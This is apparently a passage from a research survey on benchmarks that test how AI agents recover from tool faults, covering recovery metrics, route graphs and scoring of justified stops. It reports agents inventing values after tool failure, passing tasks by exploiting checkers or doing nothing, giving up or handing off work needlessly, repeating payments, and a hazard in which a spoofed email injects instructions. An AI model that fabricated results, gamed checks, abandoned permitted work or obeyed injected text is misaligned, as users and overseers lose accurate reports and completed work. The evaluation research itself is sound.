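Applying this method to *ToolRobustBench* would give each task a difficulty at each level, which a researcher could plot against the severity score to find subtypes where the two disagree. Seven models are few for this purpose, and the method works best when the models differ widely in ability. It also can't distinguish an extremely hard item from an impossible one, because when every model fails an item, a higher value of $b_i$ always fits the data better and the estimate has no upper limit.

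Difficulty also changes as models improve, whereas constructed strength stays fixed. It therefore makes sense to design the experiment around the constructed levels and report estimated difficulty as a result for the models tested.

### Whether the missing evidence was recoverable

The hardest subtype was missing evidence, where models succeeded in 14.2% of cases across the three levels. Its operations remove supporting details, thin out the results, omit an important field or cut the response short. But the expected answer is still the one from the clean task, so if the metro response lost its distance field, the correct result would still include 9 km.

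The researchers therefore checked whether the answers were still recoverable. They counted the cases that at least one of the seven models had solved, and separately asked a human annotator to judge whether the altered response in each of 60 cases was enough to recover the clean answer. The annotator answered yes, partial or no.

| Level | Solved by at least one model | Judged at least partly recoverable |
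|---|---|---|
| Light | 23 of 48 (47.9%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Medium | 25 of 48 (52.1%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Heavy | 1 of 48 (2.1%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| All | 49 of 144 (34.0%) | 41 of 60 (68.3%) |

Unless a model guessed, its success shows that it had enough information to find the answer, but not that the altered response contained it. For example, the 16 tools include a unit converter and a list sorter, and a model that loses the output of either can do the work itself from the user's request. The annotator's question was narrower because it concerned only the returned data.

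Failure by all seven models is weak evidence that a case is unsolvable. Of the 49 solved cases, 21 were solved only by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without that model, the share of cases counted as solvable would have been 19.4% instead of 34.0%. Each model also attempted each case only once. If every model had a 5% chance of solving a case, all seven would still fail about 70% of the time.

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined a harder set of 125 computer tasks that no agent had passed honestly. In 78, the task author's own solution passed, and the researchers found no sign that technical failures or a flawed checker explained the agents' failures. In 14, the author's solution failed, and in 21 there was too little evidence to decide. The other 12 had technical failures or could be passed only by exploiting the checker. A working solution is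 stronger proof of recoverability than either test in *ToolRobustBench*. That benchmark has no equivalent proof for its missing-evidence cases.

The human audit has a different weakness, which is that it counts "yes" and "partial" together, although a partial answer doesn't meet the benchmark's standard. If the metro response lost the distance but kept the time, an annotator could reasonably call the answer partly recoverable. But an agent that reported 22 minutes and said the distance was missing would not match the expected result. The annotator judged 13 of the 20 heavy cases unrecoverable, so at most seven (35%) were fully recoverable, and the true number could be zero. With only 20 cases, the 35% is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 59%.

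The researchers conclude that the failures do not come from systematically unrecoverable tasks. This is convincing for light faults, because the annotator found some usable evidence in every case, while all seven models failed in more than half. It is also plausible for medium faults. For heavy faults, however, the same audit suggests that most of the tasks were unrecoverable from the returned data. The overall figure of 68.3% obscures this because it averages the three levels.

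The paper also treats the difference between the annotator's 68.3% and the 27.8% success rate of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a gap between people and models. The comparison may overstate that gap, because the annotator got credit for partial recovery and never had to produce an answer.

The construction rules allowed this. They require a heavy version to keep a defined target, which means that the researchers have recorded a correct answer, but not that an agent has a way to reach it.

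Unrecoverable cases explain only part of the decline at the heavy level. Excluding the missing-evidence subtype would raise average success there from 49.1% to about 53%, and the other three subtypes in the tool-output family still average only about 28%. However, the researchers did not audit those three for recoverability, and some of the wrong values and competing answers may also be impossible to resolve.

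### When the right answer is to report a failure

Another way to score a response that lacks the answer is to count an honest report of the failure as correct. Golsefid does this for one group of arithmetic questions, where each level makes the problem unanswerable in a different way. At level 1, models recognised that information was missing in 92% to 95% of cases. At level 5, where the question rests on an impossible premise, three of the four models recognised the problem in only 7% to 8%. These questions help explain why o4-mini's accuracy across all types of change fell from 98% without changes to 65% at level 5. The sharp drop at the top of the scale therefore comes partly from a different kind of question rather than a more severe version of the same change.

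*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to tools. In its 1,024 test cases, the tool never returns a usable value, however often the model calls it. With a prompt like those used in deployed products, Gemini 2.5 Flash either stated a value as fact or gave a false reason for declining in 14.1% of the cases analysed. The rate was 45.3% when the tool's response had "[REDACTED]" in the field for the value, but 3.5% when the response broke off before the value, leaving an obvious gap.

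*ToolRobustBench* compares every response with the clean answer, so a model fails whether it reports that data is missing or invents a distance. The scores for missing evidence at heavy severity therefore can't show which a model tends to do. For a company deciding whether to trust an agent with refunds, that difference matters more than the success rate. A better design would sort the cases by whether the clean answer is recoverable before testing, then count that answer as correct in the recoverable cases and a report of the missing data as correct in the rest.

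### One tool call and no second attempt

All the *ToolRobustBench* results come from single tool calls that don't depend on other tools or earlier steps. In the runtime family, models correctly judged whether to retry in 94.9% of cases, but they never carried out the retry. The results measure whether a model can interpret a fault, which is only the start of a recovery.

In a longer run, missing evidence could do less harm, because an agent could repeat the lookup, try another tool or ask the user. When Xu and colleagues remove a necessary figure from a task, a simulated user supplies it if the agent asks. A heavy fault in *ToolRobustBench* might be easy to repair if the agent could ask such a user.

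A wrong value could also do more harm, because later steps may depend on it. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the clean version. In 13 of them, the model's first visible error was accepting a corrupted value and using it in later work. The 49.1% success rate under heavy faults could therefore be higher or lower than the rate at which the same models would recover in a long task.

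## Faults placed on a map of valid routes

When a tool fails permanently, an agent should find another way to finish the task or report that there is none. To judge which response is right, the experimenter has to know what other ways exist. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced *ToolMaze*, a benchmark that lists the valid routes through each task before a model writes the request given to the agent.

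### A task with two routes

Each task begins as a graph whose nodes are tool calls, with an arrow from each call to any later call that uses its output. A language model assembles the graph from 270 simulated tools, which return fixed outputs. The researchers have grouped tools that can replace one another, so software can trace every route through the graph and mark the shortest as the default. A model then writes a request to match the graph, and another model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone. If the two graphs differ, the researchers discard the task.

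Suppose a user wants the temperature in Oslo converted to Fahrenheit and emailed to a colleague. This example is simpler than real *ToolMaze* tasks, which need at least five calls. The default route calls weather service A, then a converter, then the email tool. Weather service B does the same job as A, so there are two valid routes. The table shows what happens under each kind of fault if the agent calls A.

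| Fault | First response from A | If the agent calls A again | Way to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | "Service Temporarily Unavailable" | Correct temperature | Retry A |
| Explicit, permanent | "Tool Permanently Removed" | Same error | Switch to B |
| Silent, transient | −50°C | Correct temperature | Notice the error, then retry A |
| Silent, permanent | −50°C | −50°C | Notice the error, then switch to B |

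In *PlanBench-XL*, an agent could avoid a fault in tool A by calling its substitute, B, first. *ToolMaze* instead attaches the fault to the group of substitutes, so whichever tool the agent calls first becomes faulty and the other works normally for the rest of the run. The agent meets the fault on either route and still has a way around it.

The choice of route can still affect how hard the repair is. In some groups, a single tool does the same job as a chain of several. An agent that starts with the single tool has to replace it with the whole chain after a fault, while one that starts with the chain can switch to a single call.

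The rule also can't help if the agent never reaches the group. The published percentages let readers work out how many runs met the fault, since each percentage is a fraction of at most 100 runs in tasks with one fault. In tasks with one simple substitution, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B met the explicit transient fault in 59 of 100 runs, and GLM-5.1 met it in 95.

### Four route structures

*ToolMaze* has 100 tasks for each of four structures, which the paper labels C1 to C4.

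| Structure | Response to a permanent fault | Routes per task | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single route (C1) | Stop and report the failure | 1 | 5.30 calls |
| Simple substitution (C2) | Swap one tool for another, or for a short chain | 2 | 5.75 calls |
| Alternative chains (C3) | Replace a chain of tools with a different chain | 2 | 6.66 calls |
| Several groups (C4) | Make replacements at two or more points | 6 | 11.00 calls |

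The alternative-chain tasks average two routes, the same as the simple-substitution tasks, although Zhu and colleagues describe the alternative-chain tasks as having a combinatorial space of recovery paths. The two types differ in how much work it takes to switch routes.

### Recovery rate and recovery cost

The paper's recovery rate is the share of encountered faults that the agent handles in a valid way:

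$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{faults met and handled by a valid strategy}}{\text{faults met}}.$$

A valid strategy is to retry after a transient fault, take another route, or stop when no route is left. Measuring recovery this way differs from the conditional recovery rate because it doesn't require the agent to finish the task afterwards or the clean run to have succeeded. With a warning in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 90.61% of explicit transient faults but succeeded in 75.50% of those runs.

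Recovery cost measures wasted calls. Let $c$ be the number of calls the agent makes after the first faulty response, $c^*$ the smallest number that would have been enough, and $S$ equal to 1 if the run succeeds and 0 otherwise. The cost of a run that meets the fault is

$$\text{cost} = 1 - \frac{c^*}{\max(c,\, c^*)}\,S.$$

If weather service A fails permanently, the shortest repair takes three calls: B, the converter and the email tool. An agent that tries A three more times before switching makes six calls, which gives a cost of 0.5. A failed run always has a cost of 1.

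The average cost counts runs that never encountered the fault as zero, which makes agents that often miss the fault look better. In single-route tasks with silent permanent faults and no warning, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5.1 each succeeded once in 100 runs, but their average costs were 77% and 92%. Qwen encountered the fault in 78 runs and GLM in 93. Averaging over only those runs gives a cost of about 99% for both.

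### Results for the four kinds of fault

Running the 400 base tasks without a fault and with each kind of fault gives 2,000 instances. In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported results for nine models with a limit of 25 steps. They tested the faulted runs with a standard prompt and with one that included a warning that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and advice on what to do. The average recovery rates with the warning were as follows.

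| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.44% | 38.12% |
| Silent | 27.69% | 17.58% |

Making the fault silent lowered recovery by 53.75 points for transient faults and 20.54 for permanent ones, an average of 37.15. The warning reversed only part of this drop. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's recovery rate on silent transient faults from 5.08% to 29.99%.

Agents did this badly on errors that were meant to be easy to spot. The researchers asked a model to produce values that violated common sense or basic logic, such as a negative price or a confirmed booking with no booking number. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) provides independent evidence that most of these errors were detectable. Its simple rules, derived from clean runs, included that a price is always positive. In the two more complex structures, the rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct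 results.

Failing to notice errors explains only part of the 37-point gap. The explicit messages also indicate how to respond, since "temporarily unavailable" suggests a retry and "permanently removed" suggests a switch. A reading of −50°C suggests neither, so even an agent that notices the error has to find out by trying which one works.

An agent can also get past a silent transient fault without noticing it. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, reran 180 *ToolMaze* tasks with seven open models. In one version, the software sent every call twice and showed the agent only the second response, so the repeated call cleared the transient fault before the agent saw a result. This raised task success from 39.9% to 60.4% for silent transient faults, but only from 25.6% to 27.0% for silent permanent ones.

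That method also repeated bookings, payments or messages 2.36 times per run. It hardly changed success in clean runs, so the benchmark seems not to penalize most duplicates. A policy that would fail badly in *UndoBench* can therefore score well on this benchmark.

Small differences between the June scores mean little, because each model's two published clean success rates, both apparently with the standard prompt, differ by 0.75 to 3.5 points. The scores are also dated. By October, *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had reported training a 9-billion-parameter model to a combined score of 32.28, about level with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 32.19 without the warning.

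### Why one simple substitution was easiest

Recovery, averaged over the four kinds of fault, was highest in tasks with one simple substitution. Zhu and colleagues explain that a single route leaves the agent no alternative, while the more complex structures have longer chains and more possibilities to search. The results for each kind of fault support only part of this explanation. The table gives average recovery rates with the warning for seven of the nine models. It leaves out GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the warning made much more likely to stop.

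| Structure | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single route | 87.4% | 29.1% | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Simple substitution | 78.9% | 60.6% | 34.5% | 31.2% |
| Alternative chains | 86.8% | 26.6% | 14.8% | 6.3% |
| Several groups | 65.7% | 24.5% | 18.4% | 12.9% |

Simple substitution has no advantage for explicit transient faults, where a retry is enough, but it has a large one for explicit permanent faults, where the agent can swap one tool for another. Recovery falls by more than half when the agent has to switch to a different chain, even though the number of routes is the same. This suggests that the length of the detour matters more than the number of routes.

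The explanation fits silent transient faults less well. A retry would fix them in every structure, yet recovery was 34.5% with a simple substitution and 6.1% on a single route. Perhaps some agents call both substitutes anyway, and the scoring counts the extra call as a recovery.

How the researchers built the tasks may also contribute. Their instructions for single-route tasks require every step's output to be used by a later step or the final result. For simple-substitution tasks, the researchers advise taking a value from the user's request when it is unclear whether an earlier output will fit. A corrupted output may therefore affect fewer later steps in simple-substitution tasks.

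### A stop that counts as a recovery

An agent cannot recover from a permanent fault in a task with only one valid route, but *ToolMaze* counts it as both a recovery and a success if the agent stops sensibly. This is a reasonable way to grade an individual task, but the averages then combine the ability to find another route with the willingness to give up, and a change in the prompt can raise one while lowering the other.

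GPT-5.5 shows how much this matters. The table gives recovery rates for explicit permanent faults, some of them calculated from the published averages.

| Model and prompt | Single route (should stop) | Other three structures (should switch) | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, standard | 19% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5, with warning | 86% | 29% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 14% | 32% | 28% |
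| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with warning | 26% | 43% | 39% |

The warning raised GPT-5.5's average by about 14 points, entirely because the model stopped more often when it had no route left. It became slightly worse at finding another route, and in the alternative-chain tasks its recovery rate fell from 11.11% to 5.15%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved both at stopping and at finding another route. With the warning, GPT-5.5 has the higher average, but Claude is well ahead wherever a route exists, so a company that wants its agent to finish jobs would choose the wrong model if it relied on the average.

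The likely cause is the wording of the warning. It says that different combinations of tools may work, but it also tells the agent to stop and report if no available tool can do a required step. GPT-5.5 may have concluded too early that no tool could. Reporting the single-route tasks separately would fix the problem. *Bench2Robust* (2026) separates cases where the original route still works, where the agent has to switch routes, and where no route is left.

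Even the other three structures may include some stops. In a worked example from a simple-substitution task about lights and heating, the successful run halts after a silent permanent fault. Either the fault hit a step with no substitute, or the scoring accepted a stop even though a substitute was available.

The same averaging affects the paper's claim about model size. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain of 17.85 points in clean success but only 4.88 in the recovery rate. Zhu and colleagues conclude that recovery is a separate ability that doesn't come with scale. They may be right, but the six models come from four developers and differ in much besides size. The recovery rate also combines retries, switches and stops, so it can't show which of them failed to improve.

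### Where the faults fall

*ToolMaze* can't show whether early or late faults are harder to repair, because it never moves the same fault to another step of the same task. Across tasks, the fault's position changes along with the task's structure. The construction rules forbid substitutes at the first and last steps, so a fault attached to a group always falls between them. Tasks with several groups are also about twice as long as single-route ones, so their faults can fall much later and leave fewer spare steps. Their longest routes take 15 of the 25 steps, compared with seven for the longest single route.

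Changing the kind of fault can also change its position. In the example about lights and heating, the explicit transient fault affects the tool that adjusts the temperature, while the explicit permanent fault affects the one that sets the lights. In a finance example, the transient fault affects a cryptocurrency price and the permanent fault affects a stock quote. Part of the difference between 81.44% and 38.12% could come from the faults' positions.

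The number of faults changes too. In tasks with several groups, each group can have its own fault, and the total can be estimated from the published percentages. GLM-5.1's recovery rate of 33.47% for explicit permanent faults, measured without the warning, requires at least 236 faults across only 100 runs. The rates for explicit transient faults fit a total of about 119. Agents in these tasks therefore faced roughly twice as many faults when the faults were permanent, so the drop in recovery from 65.7% to 24.5% doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone.

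The graphs would make it easy to build a cleaner experiment. The researchers could take one task, place a single fault at the same step each time, and change only whether the fault clears on a retry. They could then remove the substitute tool, so that the agent would have to stop instead of switching tools. Moving the fault to other steps in the same graph would separately test the effect of its position.

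### How complete the list of routes is

The set of recovery routes that Zhu and colleagues call provably complete is complete only for the simulated tools and the substitutes they declared. If two tools could do the same job but nobody declared them as substitutes, the set omits a route that would work. The software also prunes routes it classifies as redundant or inefficient, so an agent could finish the job by a roundabout route that isn't in the set. Searching over what the tools do would be a stronger check.

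Real services are rarely as interchangeable as the simulated tools that are declared substitutes. Two weather services may cover different cities or update at different times, and switching between payment services after a timeout could charge a customer twice. The simulated tools are good for reproducing results, but a high score on them doesn't show that an agent can judge whether a real alternative is close enough to use.

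A route on the list may also be hard for the agent to find, because none of the 270 tool descriptions includes a substitute. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested silent faults in 80 tasks from the two more complex structures. Four models completed an average of 10.9% of the tasks, and 28.1% when an automatic warning flagged the suspicious result and listed usable tools.

In a later test with two DeepSeek models, a general warning on every result made almost no difference by itself, but adding the list of tools raised completion by 11.4 points. Some failures in *ToolMaze* therefore come from models lacking information about which tools could serve as substitutes. A company could fix that by improving its tool descriptions, without changing the model.

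Dip and colleagues found a bug in the *ToolMaze* software that ran the agents. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the software executed only the first but kept the whole reply in the conversation, so the model treated the others as if they had run. Dip and colleagues corrected this in their own tests, but the June scores may understate the performance of models that often write several calls at once, in both clean and faulted runs.

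## Tasks that require a retry, a switch or a stop

In *ToolMaze*, whether an agent should switch or stop after a permanent fault depends on which routes its task has. *Bench2Robust*, released in August 2026, can require either response on the same task. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Retry, Switch, or Abstain?* as a layer of software between an agent and the tools of an existing benchmark. Most of their tests use τ²-bench and related task sets, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline or a phone company. Before each run, the software assigns one of three scenarios.

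| Scenario | Tools blocked for the whole run | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | None | Repeat calls that fail at random |
| Switch | One of two interchangeable tools | Use the other one |
| Stop | Every tool that could lead to completion | Report the problem and hand over to a person |

### How the injector chooses each response

1. Before the run, the injector sets the permanent blocks. In a switch run, it picks two interchangeable tools that matter for the task and blocks one of them at random. In a stop run, it blocks every useful route, and in a retry run it blocks nothing.
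2. Whenever the agent calls a blocked tool, the injector returns a failure message.
3. When the agent calls any other tool, the injector checks two limits. If the run has already had five random failures, or this tool has just failed twice in a row, the agent gets the correct response.
4. Otherwise, the injector draws at random. The response is clean with a probability of 60%, and the remaining 40% is spread over nine types of fault.

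Permanent blocks don't count towards either limit, and an unlucky streak can't last long enough to act like a block.

As in *PlanBench-XL*, an agent that happens to start with the unblocked tool never meets the block and has no need to switch.

### Nine random faults

| Fault | What the agent receives | Chance per call | Does the tool run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Message that the request timed out | 6% | No |
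| Rate limit | "Too many requests" | 5% | No |
| Server error | "Internal server error" | 5% | No |
| Malformed response | Garbled text | 4% | No |
| Authorization error | Refusal of access | 3% | No |
| Changed data format | Message about an unknown or missing field | 3% | No |
| Partial data | Normal response with important fields empty | 5% | Yes |
| Out-of-date data | An earlier state, such as "pending" for a delivered order | 4% | Yes |
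| Wrong value | A number that is off by 10% to 25% | 5% | Yes |

The last column follows the appendix, which says that the tool never runs when a call returns an error message, so an agent can safely repeat the call. The main text instead says that faults alter only the response the agent sees, which would mean that a cancellation still goes through when the agent gets a timeout. Chen and colleagues call the appendix's rule a simplification, and they don't simulate a request that takes effect before its confirmation is lost. The rule gives blind retries the same advantage as the timeouts in *ReliabilityBench* do. After a silent fault, however, the tool has already run, so repeating a write would carry it out again.

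The algorithm makes a separate random draw for each call, so no error in these runs was permanent. This conflicts with part of the paper's analysis, which treats authorization errors and changed data formats as persistent errors that a retry can't fix. Training improved success in runs with these two errors by 10.2 and 12.5 points, compared with 1.0 to 7.3 points for the other four explicit errors, and the researchers suggest that the agent had learned to look for another path. But under the algorithm, a retry after an authorization error is at least as likely to work as a retry after a timeout, so the gains are weak evidence that the agent learned when to switch.

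### A third attempt that always works

If an unblocked tool fails twice in a row, the third call is always fault-free. An agent that tries each call up to three times therefore gets past every error message if it has enough steps.

Without the guarantee, a run labelled "retry" could fail because of a long unlucky streak, and the experimenter would blame the agent. But the guarantee also rewards persistence, because an agent in a retry run can repeat the call after every error without judging whether the error is likely to clear.

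The limit also means that a third consecutive error from the same tool can only come from a permanent block. Real services don't guarantee this, but an agent trained in this environment could learn to rely on it and switch after exactly three errors. The training reward discourages this, since it is halved when the agent makes the same call three times and falls to zero at four. The evaluation has no such penalty and counts only whether the agent completed the task.

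### Losses in 69 of 70 comparisons

Chen and colleagues ran seven open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, on ten task sets. Faults lowered success in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by 1.8 to 46.7 points. These runs used the standard tools, so the losses come from random failures, not permanent blocks.

The size of a loss depends on how well the model did without faults. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model from 2025, completed 21.1% of the 114 telecom tasks in clean runs and 19.3% with faults, a loss of 1.8 points, or two tasks. GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5 completed about 90% of the same tasks in clean runs and lost 20 to 21 points with faults.

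### The same two systems at different severities

To test the effect of severity, the researchers compared Qwen3-4B-Thinking with a system built on it. They built the system by training the model with reinforcement learning on retail tasks with faults and adding a list of substitute tools, recovery rules and past recovery rates to its prompt. Both attempted 402 retail tasks that were not used in training, again without permanent blocks.

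| Share of clean calls | Base model | Trained system | Lead | Share of the base model's loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21.6% | 43.8% | 22.2 points | 53% |
| 80% | 35.3% | 56.0% | 20.7 points | 73% |
| 90% | 49.0% | 61.4% | 12.4 points | 84% |
| 95% | 53.2% | 62.2% | 9.0 points | 85% |

The trained system's lead shrinks by more than half as faults become rarer, partly because more runs have no faults. If 95% of calls are clean, a run of ten calls has a 60% chance of having no faults. The trained system has nothing to recover from in those runs, and without faults it is no better than the base model (63.9% compared with 64.3%).

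The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows the opposite trend. It compares how far each system fell from its own clean rate. With 60% clean calls, the base model lost 42.7 points and the trained system lost 20.1, so training and the added text avoided about half of the loss. With 95% clean calls, the losses were 11.1 and 1.7 points, a reduction of about 85%. That percentage is imprecise because the trained system's loss is only about seven tasks in a single set of runs. Still, the two measures support opposite conclusions about whether the trained system's advantage is greater when faults are common or when they are rare.

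The researchers also changed the two failure limits while keeping 60% of calls clean.

| Random failures per run | Failures in a row per tool | Base model | Trained system | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 23.9% | 52.2% | 28.3 points |
| 5 | 2 | 21.6% | 43.8% | 22.2 points |
| 7 | 3 | 21.9% | 41.8% | 19.9 points |

The limits hardly affected the base model, whose three scores are within 2.3 points of each other, but the trained system lost 10.4 points between the first row and the last. The base model probably gives up too early to meet many of the later failures. In one published example, it transferred the customer to a person after a single garbled response. Repeated pop-ups in *SkillShift-Bench* produced a similar pattern. An experimenter who tested only the base model might conclude that the limits don't matter. Both limits changed together, so the results can't show which one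 affected the trained system.

One system's lead over another therefore depends on how severe the faults are. Between these two systems, the lead ranges from slightly below zero without faults to 28.3 points, depending on the settings. The main results use 60% clean calls, which Chen and colleagues describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real failure rates. A company whose tools fail on 5% of calls should expect a gain closer to 9 points than to 22. Researchers comparing two systems should test several fault rates, including a realistic one, and report both systems' success rates without faults.

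### Did training teach the agent to switch?

Another set of runs used permanent blocks and added five substitute tools. The base model completed 31.9% of tasks in these runs, compared with 20.1% without blocks. The extra tools may have helped more than the blocks hurt. Measuring the effect of a block would require supplying the same tools in both conditions.

In the runs that hit a block, the base model with the added text succeeded 16.8% of the time. The trained model succeeded 35.3% of the time without the text and 29.7% with it. Without the text, the trained model handed 57.5% of these customers over to a person while a working substitute remained, compared with 74.3% for the base model with the text.

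This is the paper's best evidence that training improved switching, but the groups are not the same. Although the injector chooses the scenario before the run, the researchers sorted the runs afterwards by whether the agent had called a blocked tool. They counted an agent that avoided the block under "retry", or left it out if it met no fault. The researchers say this prevents a causal conclusion.

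The breakdown also fits poorly with the published averages. To match them, the untrained model would have had to succeed in 85% of the runs where it encountered no fault, and the trained model, without the added text, in 19%. Both models complete about 65% of tasks in clean runs, so the breakdown may come from a different set of runs than the averages. Reporting results by assigned scenario would avoid the sorting problem.

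### How the substitutes were judged equivalent

A switch run is solvable only if the remaining tool can do the blocked tool's job. For the retail tasks, the researchers declared the following substitutes in the environment's settings. They don't report testing whether the tools were equivalent.

| Job of the original tool | What the substitute does |
|---|---|
| Look up a product by its number | Search by product name |
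| Look up an item by its number | Find the item from its options, such as color |
| Look up one order | List all of the customer's orders in summary |
| Identify the customer by email, or by name and postcode | Identify the customer by order number |
| Look up a product and match its variants to an order | Check in one call whether an exchange is available |

Some of these look safer than others. A summary of all orders might leave out a field that the task needs, which would make a switch run impossible. The researchers evidently expected such gaps, because they added an instruction to the trained system's prompt to check after switching that the new data has every required field. In one published run, though, the agent completed an exchange using the summary and two other lookups. A real shop might also refuse to accept an order number as proof of identity.

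All five substitutes only read data. They cannot issue a refund, cancel an order or make an exchange, so the retail tests never require an agent to switch between two tools that change data.

### Impossible tasks that nobody scored

Chen and colleagues used the stop scenario in training, where it made up 10% of runs in the fourth phase and 25% in the fifth. They left it out of the evaluation because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly. The original *τ-bench* (2024) calculates the reward for a run as

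$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 only if the final database is identical to a single goal state, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 only if the agent's replies contain all the required information. If the goal state includes a refund and no tool can issue one, an agent that admits this scores zero, as does an agent that invents a confirmation.

The training reward also gives no credit for a correct stop, although a failed run can earn up to 0.3 for the required actions it completed. After impossible runs were added to the training, the share of runs that ended with a handover to a person rose from 23.7% to 33.3%. The agent may have been learning when to stop or just giving up more often, and the researchers don't claim that it learned to stop correctly.

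Gupta's *AgentFaultBench* counts runs with a revoked permission as failures, even though the task is then impossible. Scoring impossible runs this way only lowers the highest score an agent can reach. Giving credit whenever the agent leaves the database unchanged would also be simple, but an agent that does nothing would then pass every impossible task.

An agent can pass some ordinary tasks by doing nothing, such as those where it should refuse to refund a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks in *τ-bench*. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found 5 such tasks among 115 in retail. An agent that gives up after a fault can pass these tasks without having recovered, so the success rate under faults may overstate how often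 agents recover, especially on airline tasks.

The scoring rules also change between versions. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release of τ²-bench lets a language model judge extra requirements in 112 retail tasks, but only 40 of those tasks list any, so most retail tasks are still scored on the database alone.

### Scoring a correct stop

A better scoring system would separate justified stops from other ways of not finishing. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) uses seven outcome labels, including "safely escalated" for a justified handover and "unnecessarily failed" for a task the agent could have completed. The labels come from the system's final state and a record of what happened, not from the agent's closing message. Not acting counts as correct when the task's policy requires it.

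*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each solvable task with a version in which one change makes stopping the right response. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. To pass the second version, an agent has to say that it is stopping or ask for clarification. In results from July 2026, GPT-5 passed 62.3% of the pairs in which the change was a tool failure. It stopped correctly in every pair whose solvable version it had completed, so it failed a pair only when it failed the solvable version, which a single score for stopping would not have shown.

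However, the solvable version in these pairs has no fault. An agent that always stops at the first error message would therefore do well, even if it also stopped at errors that a retry would fix. A recovery experiment also needs pairs in which both versions begin with the same error but only one can be completed.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, come closer to this by mixing temporary and permanent faults in coding tasks. For each permanent fault, they define the evidence an agent needs before it should ask for help. If the source files are read-only, for example, the agent must have had an edit refused and then either checked who owns the files or failed to change their permissions. A stop is too early if the agent doesn't yet have this evidence, and too late if it comes long after.

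In October 2026 results for eight models, agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs with faults that needed outside help, after 7.5 steps on average. Yet 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. Giving agents a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut that share to 6.7%. It also led agents to hand over the task in ten runs with temporary faults without doing any work, although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of the ten handovers came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. An experiment with only permanent faults would not have shown these handovers or the drop in success.

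*Bench2Robust* could score its stop runs in the same way. Given its limit on consecutive failures, three errors in a row from every relevant tool prove that the agent has no way left to complete the task. This is a strict standard, and a sensible agent might stop sooner, so the scoring should also accept a handover after the agent has retried each tool once and tried the substitutes.

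## Single and combined faults

An agent might be able to recover from either a lost refund confirmation or a broken payment-records tool, but not from both together. Testing each fault alone would not reveal this problem, and a per-call failure rate produces such combinations only by chance. To study them, an experimenter has to choose the faults and run the same task with each one alone and with all of them together.

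### Four hazards, separately and together

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) tested single and combined hazards using 618 tasks in AppWorld's simulated applications. They made up to six versions of each task, all with the same instruction and correct final state. One version is harmless, up to four contain one hazard each, and the last contains all of the hazards. In one task, the user asks the agent to change the password for Venmo, a payment app, to one the user has picked.

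| Hazard | Example from the password task |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised instruction | Michael, someone close to the user, emails to suggest a different password |
| Injected instruction | An email that imitates Venmo's asks for the new password |
| Request outside the task | A friend asks for the new password by text, which requires an app the task does not need |
| Failed write | The call that changes the password returns an error that does not say whether the change took effect |

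Of the four hazards, only the failed write is a tool fault; the other three are text written by someone other than the user. For most types of write, the agent sees the same error whether or not the failed call took effect, so neither always retrying nor never retrying is safe. Agents are also instructed not to ask the user for confirmation, so they cannot settle a conflict that way.

The table gives success rates from September 2026 for all 16 models on average and for three of the strongest.

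| Version | Average | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 69.5% | 90.8% | 96.6% | 92.5% |
| Unauthorised instruction | 37.7% | 66.7% | 45.6% | 32.8% |
| Injected instruction | 62.8% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 80.2% |
| Request outside the task | 53.6% | 65.2% | 53.2% | 52.9% |
| Failed write | 56.6% | 91.0% | 96.2% | 79.1% |
| All hazards | 31.3% | 72.5% | 56.0% | 29.5% |

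The failed write lowered average success by about 13 points but had almost no effect on Astra or Fable. These success rates leave out some of the harm. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 had to pay eight coworkers $200 each, and the first payment went through but returned an error. In one attempt the model checked its payments and continued, and in another it paid the first coworker twice. Both attempts passed because the checker verified the recipients and the size of each payment but not the number of payments.

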